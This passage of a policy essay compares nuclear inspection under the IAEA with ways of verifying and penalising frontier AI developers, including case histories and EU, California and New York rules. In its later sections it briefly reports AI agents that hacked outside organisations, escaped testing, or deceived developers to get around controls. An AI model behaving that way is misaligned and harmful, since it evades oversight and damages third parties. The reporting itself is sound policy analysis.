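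Seals and cameras cannot help at an undeclared site, but inspectors can look there for the microscopic particles that handling uranium or plutonium leaves on walls and equipment. They can collect these particles by wiping a surface with a very clean cotton cloth. A laboratory can then find a single particle about a thousandth of a millimetre across and measure its isotopes, which may show that a plant enriched uranium beyond the level it declared.

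The method is so sensitive that a speck from an inspector's sleeve could implicate an innocent state. Inspectors therefore work in pairs, with one handling the cloth and the other touching everything else, and they can swipe their own hands and clothing before going in. The agency uses a network of 26 laboratories, run by 13 countries and the European Commission, and regularly compares their results, which serves much the same purpose as the backchecks in Gujarat.

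A finished training run leaves no physical residue like this dust. A developer can delete its logs, and the chips will look the same afterwards. Any remaining trace would probably be in somebody else's records, such as an electricity bill or a cloud company's invoices.

### Short-notice access

Advance notice gives a violator time to hide evidence. Under INFCIRC/153, the IAEA gives at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent, and a week's notice elsewhere. It may make some routine inspections without notice. The Additional Protocol lets it ask to visit other locations with 24 hours' notice. Inspectors already at a declared site can ask to see another building there with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols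 to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*.

At some fuel factories, the operator deposits its operating data in a secure electronic mailbox, often daily. Inspectors then arrive at random and check the factory against entries the operator made before it knew they were coming. They can also inspect several plants at once, so a state cannot cover a shortage at one plant with material borrowed from another.

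An AI developer could keep a similar mailbox. Each day it would file a record of what every cluster of chips was running, with a cryptographic hash of the model's weights. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Inspectors could not reconstruct the weights from the hash, but they could use it to tell if the developer later showed them a different model. If inspectors had a one-in-30 chance of visiting on any given day, they would have a 64 percent chance of arriving during a secret 30-day run (1 − (29/30)³⁰), but only a 3 percent chance of arriving during a one-day breach.

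### Setting effort by state

The IAEA used to inspect similar plants in much the same way everywhere. It now writes individual plans, called state-level approaches, for many states. For each plan, analysts list the technically plausible ways the state could acquire a significant quantity of nuclear material and estimate how long each would take. They class a route as near-term if it takes two years or less and long-term if it takes five or more. Short routes, and those involving plutonium or highly enriched uranium, get higher detection goals and more inspection. The plan also takes into account the state's record-keeping, its cooperation and the agency's past experience there, but the analysis does not consider whether the state wants a bomb.

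By mid-2025 the agency had used its latest method for 45 states. The expected number of field visits stayed the same or fell in almost all of them, so the method mainly shifted effort towards the most sensitive material.

The IAEA can inspect some of a state's plants less once it has drawn what it calls the broader conclusion, that all the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It can draw this conclusion if the state has accepted the Additional Protocol and the agency finds no sign of diversion or undeclared activity. For 2024 the IAEA drew it for 75 of the 137 states with a full agreement and the protocol. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) gives the same number for 2025, with 63 states still under evaluation.

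A state's good standing depends on what inspectors can verify as well as on what the state has done. The IAEA could not draw the broader conclusion for Ukraine in 2025 because conditions beyond Ukraine's control kept inspectors from checking some material, although they found no sign of a proliferation problem. The year before, the agency drew no conclusion for 15 states whose outdated agreements limited its powers. AI auditors would also benefit from a verdict between compliance and breach. A developer that withheld records could then lose its good standing without an auditor proving that it broke a rule, and one whose records burned in a fire could face extra inspections without being accused of cheating.

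An AI regulator that followed the IAEA would give most attention to the companies closest to a dangerous capability, even if they had perfect records. American pollution inspectors give much of their attention to plants with past breaches. The nuclear approach is better suited to breaches that cannot be undone. It would be less useful for dividing effort among six frontier developers, since most of them would probably be classed as close to a dangerous capability.

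### Euratom and ABACC

Two groups of countries run their own inspections in addition to IAEA safeguards, according to Hiroshima for Peace. In the European Union, inspectors from the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) check civil nuclear material on behalf of the European Commission. Argentina and Brazil inspect each other through a joint agency called ABACC.

ABACC, the Brazilian-Argentine nuclear inspection agency, is more unusual than the IAEA because its Brazilian inspectors visit Argentine plants and its Argentine inspectors visit Brazilian ones. The two countries were regional rivals, and each had secretly developed uranium enrichment. In 1991 they agreed to open their plants to each other, and that December they signed a further agreement with ABACC and the IAEA. The IAEA also checks both countries and draws its own conclusions.

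Neighbours make good inspectors because they understand the technology and would be the first to suffer from a secret bomb. But two neighbours could also agree to overlook each other's lapses. The IAEA's presence makes such a deal much riskier.

Sharing equipment saves the agencies money but makes the layers of monitoring less independent. National and regional authorities have supplied cameras and review software for joint use. If both agencies rely on the same camera, a fault or skilled tampering defeats both. The IAEA therefore tests shared equipment, authenticates its data, and won't base a conclusion on a device whose critical parts someone may have compromised. Extra inspectors at declared plants also do little to reveal hidden ones. Neither Argentina nor Brazil accepted the Additional Protocol for more than two decades after 1997.

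Developers could copy ABACC by lending engineers to inspect one another under a public inspectorate that checked them all. But because developers compete for customers, they would have a stronger motive than Argentina and Brazil to use what they learned. Competition law would also limit what the visiting engineers could see. The model fits governments better. The United States and China, for example, could inspect each other's largest data centres while a third body checked both.

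### What inspectors could count in AI

Chips are the closest thing in AI to nuclear material. They are physical objects, only a few factories can make the most advanced ones, and a developer needs tens of thousands of them to train a frontier model. A regulator could record each chip's serial number at the factory, track the chip through every sale and check that it is in the data centre. Inspectors could then detect that a chip had been moved, much as nuclear inspectors can detect that plutonium has been taken from its container.

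Electricity use is also hard to hide. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, 100,000 chips draw 140 megawatts, enough for more than 100,000 American homes. The IAEA already monitors power at research reactors, using instruments that measure the coolant's temperature and flow to calculate the reactor's output. The result can reveal whether the operator used the reactor to make undeclared material. An electricity meter at a data centre could likewise reveal a large training run.

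Inspectors need more than a count of chips and hours to find out what the chips were computing. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory. Inspectors would check whether the snapshots from a sample of chips matched a training run the developer had declared.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the most detailed accounts of how governments could check compliance. It describes six largely independent approaches: one uses security features built into the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three depend on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The approaches overlap, so a cheat who defeated one would still have to get past the others. But some of the technology does not exist yet or has not been seriously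 tested against attack, and the proposals cover only projects that use thousands of advanced chips.

Inspectors cannot count algorithms or intentions the way they count nuclear material. A better training method may fit in a short document or in an engineer's memory. Neither power readings nor a cloud company's records show what a training run is for. Weights can be counted only while they stay in one place, because copying them leaves the original behind and an inventory shows no loss. To protect weights, inspectors would have to monitor the connections through which copies could leave.

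### Protecting secrets

Nuclear plants have secrets too, including some that would help another state build a bomb. Under the Additional Protocol, a state can ask for managed access, which lets it cover equipment or restrict where inspectors go, provided they can still do their job. At plants with limits on how far they may enrich uranium, inspectors may enter the centrifuge halls at short notice, under rules that protect the centrifuge design. Brazil went further in 2004 and put its centrifuges at Resende behind panels. After a dispute, the IAEA accepted an arrangement that let inspectors see the pipes and valves around the centrifuges but not the centrifuges themselves.

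An AI inspector could similarly run an agreed test program on the developer's own computers and take away only the result. The inspector might learn that a model had passed a particular test, or that its hash matched the one in the mailbox, without seeing the weights. Both sides would need to trust the program and the computer it ran on. That is harder than trusting a panel in front of a centrifuge, because an altered computer can look normal.

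A leak would also be more damaging at an AI developer, because stolen weights are ready to use, whereas someone who steals a centrifuge drawing still has to build the centrifuges, which can take years. Developers therefore have a legitimate reason to limit access, but they can also use it as an excuse. The IAEA's rules leave room for abuse because a state can refuse individual inspectors. If AI developers had the same right without limits, they would soon be choosing their own auditors again.

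### The sceptics' case

Sceptics argue that the nuclear comparison makes AI look much easier to inspect than it is. A significant quantity of plutonium is the same today as it was 50 years ago, but the computing power needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a model that takes a month to train on 100,000 chips could be trained in the same time on 12,500 chips two years later and on fewer than 1,600 after four. The smallest of these clusters would draw little more than 2 megawatts, which a large office building might use.

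An inspectorate could respond by lowering its threshold every year, but would then have to watch many more data centres, most of them doing ordinary work. Uranium and plutonium have few civilian uses, and states already track who holds them, whereas advanced AI chips number in the millions and also run search engines, drug research and customer service. A determined cheat could spread a training run over several sites or run it more slowly on fewer chips. The IAEA faces the same tactic when a state diverts small amounts of material over many months.

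The IAEA's results are also less reassuring than the number of inspections suggests. In 2025, after more than half a century of safeguards, it could rule out signs of undeclared activity in only 75 states, even with a treaty, mature instruments and a material that leaves traces.

These arguments are stronger against inspecting everyone who might build a dangerous model than against inspecting frontier developers, because the most capable models still need very large runs, even as older capabilities take less compute to reproduce. Inspectors could probably verify a freeze on large training runs by counting chips, but they would still need auditors and employees to find skipped tests and hidden results.

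## What happens after nuclear inspectors report a violation

IAEA inspectors report what they find, and diplomats decide what to do about it. The inspectors cannot fine a state or close one of its plants. The agency's board has referred Iraq, North Korea and Iran to the UN Security Council. The referral took a few weeks in one case and years in others, and inspectors eventually lost access in all three countries.

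### From an anomaly to sanctions

A case usually starts with an anomaly, such as a gap in a plant's accounts or a uranium particle that the state's declaration does not explain. Agency staff ask the state for an explanation. If the answer does not satisfy them, the Director General can request a special inspection, which may cover places that routine visits do not. The state has to agree to the extra access unless the 35-member Board of Governors declares it "essential and urgent". The state must then allow it at once, even if it disputes the request.

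| Step | Who decides | Vote needed |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for an explanation | Agency staff | None |
| Requesting a special inspection | Director General | None |
| Declaring access urgent | Board of Governors | Majority of those voting |
| Reporting a suspected breach to the Board | Director General | None |
| Finding non-compliance | Board of Governors | Majority of those voting |
| Referring the case to the Security Council | Board of Governors | Majority of those voting |
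| Imposing UN sanctions | Security Council | Nine of 15 members, and no veto |

Under INFCIRC/153, the Board can refer a case without proof that a state diverted material if the agency cannot verify that there was no diversion, so a state cannot escape referral just by hiding its records. The IAEA's Statute obliges the Board to report non-compliance to the Security Council but sets no deadline, which leaves the timing to the Board's members.

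The agency itself can impose only mild penalties. The Board can cut off technical assistance and ask for the return of equipment, and the agency's full membership can suspend a state's rights by a two-thirds vote. A government that wants a bomb would lose little from either. Heavier penalties have to come from the Security Council, where the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France each have a veto.

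| Case | First sign | Finding | Referral | Security Council sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | June 1991 | July 1991 | July 1991 | In force since August 1990, over Kuwait |
| North Korea | 1992 | April 1993 | April 1993 | October 2006 |
| Iran, secret nuclear plants | August 2002 | September 2005 | February 2006 | December 2006 |
| Iran, uranium traces | 2019 | June 2025 | September 2026 | Earlier sanctions returned in September 2025 |

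### Iraq: a clean record and a hidden programme

Before 1991, inspectors visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, about twice a year and found the declared reactor fuel in place. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were secretly working on nuclear weapons, partly on the same site. The textbook *Deterring Nuclear Proliferation* (Rosenthal, Fishbone and colleagues, 2019) includes a plan of Tuwaitha that shows which activities were declared and which were not. Inspectors had no routine access to the undeclared buildings, so they had almost no chance of detecting the weapons work, and no schedule of penalties could have made up for that.

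After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. In June 1991 they chased a convoy of trucks carrying equipment for enriching uranium, and Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads. The Board found Iraq in non-compliance on 18 July. The Board could act so quickly because nobody needed Iraq's consent and few governments would defend Iraq.

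In August 1990, Iraq began a crash project to make a bomb from its safeguarded reactor fuel. This was its worst violation, but a routine inspection that November found nothing wrong. Inspectors learned of the project only in 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

Iraq had a reason to tolerate inspectors after the war, because the Council had made the end of the oil embargo depend on their findings. By 1998 the inspectors had dismantled the nuclear programme, but Iraq stopped cooperating that year, after American officials had suggested that sanctions would last as long as Saddam Hussein stayed in power. Harrington's model predicts this response, since a firm that can almost never regain good standing has no reason to reform. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Iraq had already obstructed inspectors for years.

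The inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and stayed out for almost four years. Without them, Western intelligence agencies assumed that Iraq was reviving its nuclear programme. Inspectors returned in November 2002, and in March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived programme. The United States and its allies invaded two weeks later and found no such programme either.

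### North Korea: detection and withdrawal

North Korea first let inspectors in under its full safeguards agreement in 1992. It declared that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, and had produced about 90 grams. Laboratory analysis of samples from the plant showed that it had separated plutonium several times, and American satellite photographs showed two sites where it appeared to be hiding the waste.

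Director General Hans Blix requested a special inspection of the two sites on 9 February 1993. The Board backed the request on 25 February and gave North Korea a month to comply. On 12 March, North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice. The Board voted 28 to 2 to refer the case to the Council on 1 April, seven weeks after Blix's request. In May the Council called on North Korea to comply but imposed no penalty.

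North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty a day before it took effect. In 1994 it unloaded fuel from its reactor without letting inspectors take the measurements that could have shown how much plutonium it had made. On 10 June the agency's Board imposed the smallest sanction available, cutting off most technical assistance. North Korea responded three days later by leaving the agency.

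A deal with the United States that October froze the reactor in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two new reactors. Inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years. The reactor could make about 6 kg of plutonium a year, so the freeze kept North Korea from making roughly 48 kg, or six significant quantities. But inspectors never got into the waste sites, and North Korea worked on uranium enrichment elsewhere.

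In late 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and stopped oil shipments to the country. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December and announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003. The IAEA Board referred the case to the UN Security Council again in February, but the Council did not impose sanctions over the nuclear programme until October 2006, days after the country's first nuclear test.

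### Iran: two decades of escalation

In August 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed two secret nuclear sites, including an enrichment plant under construction at Natanz. By November 2003 the Director General had reported that Iran had hidden enrichment work for 18 years. The Board criticised Iran but did not find it in non-compliance, because Britain, France and Germany had persuaded it to suspend enrichment and accept wider inspections.

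Iran resumed part of the work in August 2005. That September, the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions. The following February, it voted 27 to 3 to refer Iran to the Council. The Council first demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium, then imposed several rounds of sanctions. A nuclear deal in 2015 suspended the sanctions in exchange for limits on enrichment and closer inspection.

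The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran learned that compliance would not protect it from sanctions, and it began exceeding the limits a year later. It also cut back inspectors' access several times after other governments increased pressure on it.

| Pressure on Iran | Access that Iran withdrew |
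|---|---|
| Referral to the Security Council, February 2006 | Stopped applying the Additional Protocol |
| Return of American sanctions from 2018 | Stopped applying the Additional Protocol again in February 2021 |
| Criticism by the Board, June 2022 | Removed 27 cameras |
| Finding of non-compliance, then air strikes, June 2025 | Suspended cooperation with the agency |
| Return of UN sanctions, September 2025 | Abandoned a new agreement on resuming inspections |

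The June 2025 finding concerned uranium traces at undeclared sites. Western officials suspect the traces come from a secret weapons programme that ended in 2003, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the day after the finding, as Geo News' *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral* (2026) recounts, and the United States joined in. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency later that month, citing its failure to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026).

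In June 2026 the IAEA Board demanded that Iran provide access and account for its enriched uranium, calling both "essential and urgent" (Stephanie Liechtenstein, *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation*, 2026). On 9 September it referred Iran to the UN Security Council by 23 votes to 3, with eight abstentions. Russia and China voted against the referral, and the Arms Control Association judged the Council unlikely to act (*IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026).

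Inspectors still could not enter the bombed sites in late November 2026. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The IAEA last put Iran's stock of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent at 440.9 kg, which contains up to 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors are supposed to verify such material every month but have been unable to for about 17 months. They also do not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which they were due to visit on the day the strikes began, according to *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026).

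Iran's ambassador defended its refusal by telling the Board that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect, according to state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). In September he called safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible". The four Western governments that proposed the referral reply that the Director General sees no technical obstacle. Iran's president has offered to accept verification as part of a wider agreement. The head of parliament's national security committee has said that parliament could quickly pass a law to leave the treaty if the leadership decided to, according to the Russian parliamentary newspaper Parlamentskaya Gazeta (2026).

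### Separating the monitor from the punisher

The IAEA's staff may not take instructions from any government and do not decide what follows from their reports, which makes them easier to believe. In March 2003 the agency could contradict the United States about Iraq because it had no war or sanctions policy to defend. Mixing inspection with a government's own work can end the inspections. The commission that searched Iraq for chemical and biological weapons never worked there again after newspapers reported in 1999 that American intelligence had used its inspections to spy on the country.

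Separating monitoring from enforcement protects the monitor less well when other governments use its findings to justify force. The agency's staff did not order the June 2025 strikes on Iran, but Iran treats the agency as partly responsible. Iran has also complained to the agency about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and asked for assurances that inspectors' information would stay confidential. Some of this may be a pretext, but an inspected party that believes inspection reports help its enemies choose targets has a real reason to keep inspectors out.

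Separation also means that the punisher can ignore the monitor. The Board voted 23 to 3 to refer Iran to the Council. Eight days later, the Council voted 11 to 2 to renew a panel of experts that was supposed to monitor the sanctions on Iran, but Russia and China vetoed the renewal. Any one of the five permanent members can protect an offender from almost any penalty, much as a government that relies on a large firm may protect it from closure.

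The 2015 Iran nuclear deal included a mechanism, called snapback, that prevented permanent members of the UN Security Council from vetoing the return of sanctions. If a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used snapback in August 2025, and the sanctions returned on 27 September despite objections from Russia and China.

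Russia and China could still hinder enforcement. The Security Council needed consensus to appoint the expert panel, so it went without one for a year, according to Nichols's *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (2026). Russia and China then vetoed the panel in September 2026. Russia maintains that the snapback was illegal and that the Council's work on the Iranian nuclear issue ended in October 2025, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). The sanctions remain in force, but no UN experts check who breaks them. A Russian veto similarly ended the monitoring of sanctions on North Korea in March 2024, according to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026).

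Lawmakers could build the same default into penalties for AI developers. If an auditor found that a developer had skipped a test, the law could block the model's release after 30 days unless the regulator published a decision to allow it. Officials who wanted to spare a company would then have to say so publicly instead of doing nothing. Monitoring would also have to continue by default, or a reluctant government could leave the penalty in place and stop funding the inspectors.

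### Did gradual pressure give violators time?

The timelines support critics of gradual pressure. Iran's first referral came three and a half years after the disclosure of its secret plants, and sanctions came ten months after that. Hassan Rouhani, Iran's chief negotiator at the time and later its president, said in a speech published in 2005 that Iran had finished a uranium conversion plant at Isfahan while talking to the Europeans. North Korea conducted its first nuclear test more than 13 years after its first referral.

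Defenders reply that inspectors kept working for most of that time. Iran paused enrichment while it negotiated. During the harsher phase after the referral, it expanded from a test line of 164 centrifuges in early 2006 to about 19,000 installed machines by 2013. But inspectors stayed at the declared plants throughout and counted the machines. Their measurements showed how much enriched uranium Iran had in June 2025.

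Neither side can show what would have happened otherwise. Iran might have expanded just as fast without a referral, and early sanctions might have stopped the expansion or driven Iran out of the treaty. Inspectors' presence is also little evidence of whether a country has hidden sites. Iran built a second enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow and disclosed it in 2009, after Western intelligence agencies had found it.

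Sudden, severe force has a mixed record too. The 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three of Iran's known working enrichment plants, which sanctions had never done. But the strikes also ended the monthly checks on material for as many as ten bombs. Delay does the most harm when the offender uses the time to build something irreversible. Force does the most harm when the dangerous item is small enough to move, and copied model weights would be much easier to move than uranium. An enforcer that shut down a developer's data centre without first securing the weights could lose track of them in the same way.

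### The price of refusing inspectors

A party that is hiding a breach will admit inspectors only if it expects a larger penalty for refusing. Suppose inspectors have a 90 percent chance of proving the breach, and the penalty for it is $1 billion. Admitting them costs the offender $900 million on average, so the penalty for refusing has to be at least that much. It should therefore be close to the penalty for the worst breach inspectors might find.

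North Korea suffered much less than that. It gave notice of withdrawal when the agency asked to see two waste sites, before anyone had imposed a penalty, and the Council then went 13 years without penalizing its refusal. Iraq admitted inspectors while it believed their verdict could end the embargo. Iran in 2026 already faces sanctions and air strikes, so the threat of more sanctions adds little. Its position resembles that of Stigler's thief, who will lose a hand anyway. An offer might work better than a threat here, and the IAEA has suggested that Iran consider "technical and gradual measures" to bring inspectors back. Sanctions could lapse in stages as each site opened, as the Federal Reserve's restrictions on Wells Fargo did.

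A developer under binding national law is in a weaker position than any of these states. It cannot withdraw from the law on three months' notice, and a court can order it to admit inspectors. A regulator could also treat refusal as a breach and suspend new releases until inspectors had returned. But under a voluntary accord, a developer can leave much as North Korea left the treaty, and it is most likely to do so just after an inspector asks about something it wants to hide. Members would need to agree in advance on a penalty for leaving during an open investigation, such as the loss of government contracts.

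## Penalties in the AI rules now in force

In the European Union, a developer that refuses to hand over documents faces the same maximum fine as one that breaks a safety rule. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has no penalty for refusing an investigator. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, takes most of its duties from SB 53 but fines later violations more heavily.

| | European Union | California | New York |
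|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Breaking a duty for general-purpose models, withholding information or access, or ignoring an order | A missing document, a false statement, an unreported incident, or a breach of the developer's own framework | Much the same as California, plus a missing ownership statement |
| First response | Talks or a request for information | Lawsuit | $1,000 a day for a missing ownership statement, otherwise a penalty action |
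| Next responses | Evaluation of the model, then an order to fix, restrict or withdraw it | None | Higher fines for later violations |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who decides | European Commission | A court, if the attorney general sues | Attorney general's action for large fines, a state office for daily ones |
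| Appeal | EU Court of Justice | Higher state courts | State courts |

### The European Union

The Commission's AI Office has enforced the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, must also test for serious dangers and reduce them.

The office can begin with informal talks and then request documents. If the answers are inadequate, or it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint outside experts to do so, and it can demand access to the source code. The Commission can then order the developer to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer can avoid an order by offering commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

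Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, describes the start of these powers as the end of a grace period. The €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million, because 3 percent of turnover is more than that for larger companies.

The Act requires the Commission to set each fine according to the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, and to take account of commitments made under the EU's Code of Practice. The Act has no separate scale for repeat offenders, so a first offence can bring the maximum fine if it is grave enough.

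Fines could take years. Under a draft procedure that Rijo (2026) describes in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, the AI Office would have five years to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. A company that values next year's dollar at 90 cents would discount a fine five years away to 59 percent of its amount (0.9⁵), and one that values it at 50 cents would discount it to 3 percent. The Commission's first fine under another technology law, the Digital Services Act, came almost two years after it opened the case against the social network X.

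The draft would also allow only an accused developer's outside advisers to see the Commission's file. This protects rivals' secrets, but it keeps the evidence from the engineers most likely to spot a mistake in it.

### California

SB 53's fines apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The California Business and Professions Code's *§ 22757.15* (2025) bases the amount on the severity of the violation, not on whether the developer has committed earlier ones. Only the attorney general can sue for the fines.

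The law mostly enforces rules that developers write for themselves. A developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, but can decide how demanding to make it. A dangerous release is a violation only if it breaks the developer's own framework or the developer lied about the risk. This gives a cautious company a reason to promise less, because the attorney general could sue over any specific promise it breaks.

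Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), they cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Removing the audits probably weakened deterrence as much as cutting the fine did, because it left the state dependent on companies' own reports, whistleblowers and outsiders who read the published documents.

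The narrower definition of an incident already matters. A developer must report a loss of control that causes death, bodily injury or a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. It must also report a model that deceives it to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An AI agent that breaks into another company's computers without hurting anyone may fall outside these categories.

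### New York

New York's fines also shrank during negotiations. The legislature had passed limits of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but an amendment cut both by 90 percent, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly preferred a flat $1 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), so the higher penalty for repeat violations was also in dispute.

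Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) states that developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours in New York, compared with 15 days in California. The shorter deadline gives New York earlier warning but will probably lead to more late reports. A late report could make the developer's next violation subject to the $3 million penalty limit, even if that violation is of a very different kind.

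Only the ownership statement has a penalty that grows by the day. After notice and a hearing, a developer that fails to file one, or to correct false information, can be charged $1,000 a day. The charges would take almost three years to reach $1 million. An honest developer can use the hearing to correct a clerical error at little cost. Because the penalty grows daily, developers also have some reason not to delay.

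New York is still hiring the people who will enforce the law. Its oversight office made its first full-time hire in September, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026), and opened its registration portal on 10 November. A week later, the attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit, according to *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026).

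### The fines compared with revenue

The table compares each maximum fine with OpenAI's reported 2025 revenue of about $13 billion. The last column applies the earlier deterrence condition, assuming a 20 percent chance of detection and no loss beyond the fine.

| Maximum fine | Amount | Share of revenue | Time OpenAI takes to earn it | Largest gain it can deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, or New York's first violation | $1 million | 0.008% | 40 minutes | $200,000 |
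| New York, later violations | $3 million | 0.023% | 2 hours | $600,000 |
| European Union | $390 million | 3% | 11 days | $78 million |

Of the three, only the EU's fine could deter a developer from skipping a test to save $50 million. For Google, a fine of 3 percent of its parent company's 2025 revenue would be about $12 billion, if the Commission counted the whole group. New York's higher fine for a second violation adds little deterrence, because it is at most $2 million more than the first, and the later loss in that example had to be about $277 million.

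Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026) warn in *Global AI Governance Overview* that one decision can violate several laws at once and so attract several penalties. Under these three laws, the overlap adds little to the total. A false statement that drew the maximum fine for a first violation under all three would cost OpenAI $392 million, of which the two states would collect $2 million.

The states' low limits on fines are easier to defend for paperwork violations. Writing an overdue report probably costs less than $1 million, so a $1 million fine could be enough if detection is nearly certain, as it is when a required document is missing from a website. But the same limit applies to a deliberate lie about a catastrophic risk. A developer that has already broken its framework risks only another $1 million by lying about it, so the fine does little to deter the lie.

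How a court counts violations could matter more than the limit on each one. California's general unfair competition law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson under that law and a related one. The total was so large because the company had sent out so many misleading communications about its pelvic mesh implants. No court has yet decided what counts as one violation of SB 53.

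### The first cases

No authority had announced a fine against a frontier developer under these laws by early December 2026. The EU has gone furthest in using a law written for AI. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models that pose systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests. Because they went to so many companies, the requests are closer to a routine inspection than an accusation.

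The EU is also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubt about whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, which seems to exempt an experimental model. But according to its preamble, developers should manage systemic risks throughout a model's life. If the exemption applies, the Commission could not use its power to fine a developer 3 percent of its turnover for this kind of accident.

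In California, the most specific allegation came from the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies. In May, OpenAI published a framework that promised to assign each new model one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. In *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) reports that OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing tiers for any of them. OpenAI had assessed the two full releases under its older Preparedness Framework, which does not cover loss of control, according to the Midas Project. OpenAI says it is confident that it complied.

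Outsiders can check for this breach by reading public documents, so it is likely to be detected even without auditors. If each release counts as one violation, OpenAI could pay at most $3 million. If each missing tier counts as one, there are 12 violations and the maximum is $12 million. The attorney general has not announced a case on this point.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta responded to the Hugging Face attack by opening a formal investigation in September, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. His office subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of that month, and Bonta sued the company on 16 November. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. Bonta says OpenAI had admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times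 during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

The complaint's title page cites the unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. One likely reason is that SB 53's list of reportable incidents may not include the attack. Another is that the older laws let a court order OpenAI to change how it tests models, whereas SB 53's penalty section allows only fines. The state also accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies, which would breach SB 53 only if those policies were part of the published framework.

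Private groups have also gone to court, although neither state's AI law gives them a right to sue over these violations. On 12 November, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks a court order, not fines. Such suits make it harder for an attorney general to ignore a breach, but a developer's most severe penalty could then come from a judge applying a law that does not specifically address AI.

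### The White House accord

The federal government has no comparable law. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies agreed to the White House accord, which set out four commitments without dates. The companies added deadlines in December, as Stan reports.

| What each company promised | Due by |
|---|---|
| A team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
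| A contract with an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| A published schedule for introducing technical controls | End of December 2026 |
| Basic company standards for those controls | End of January 2027 |
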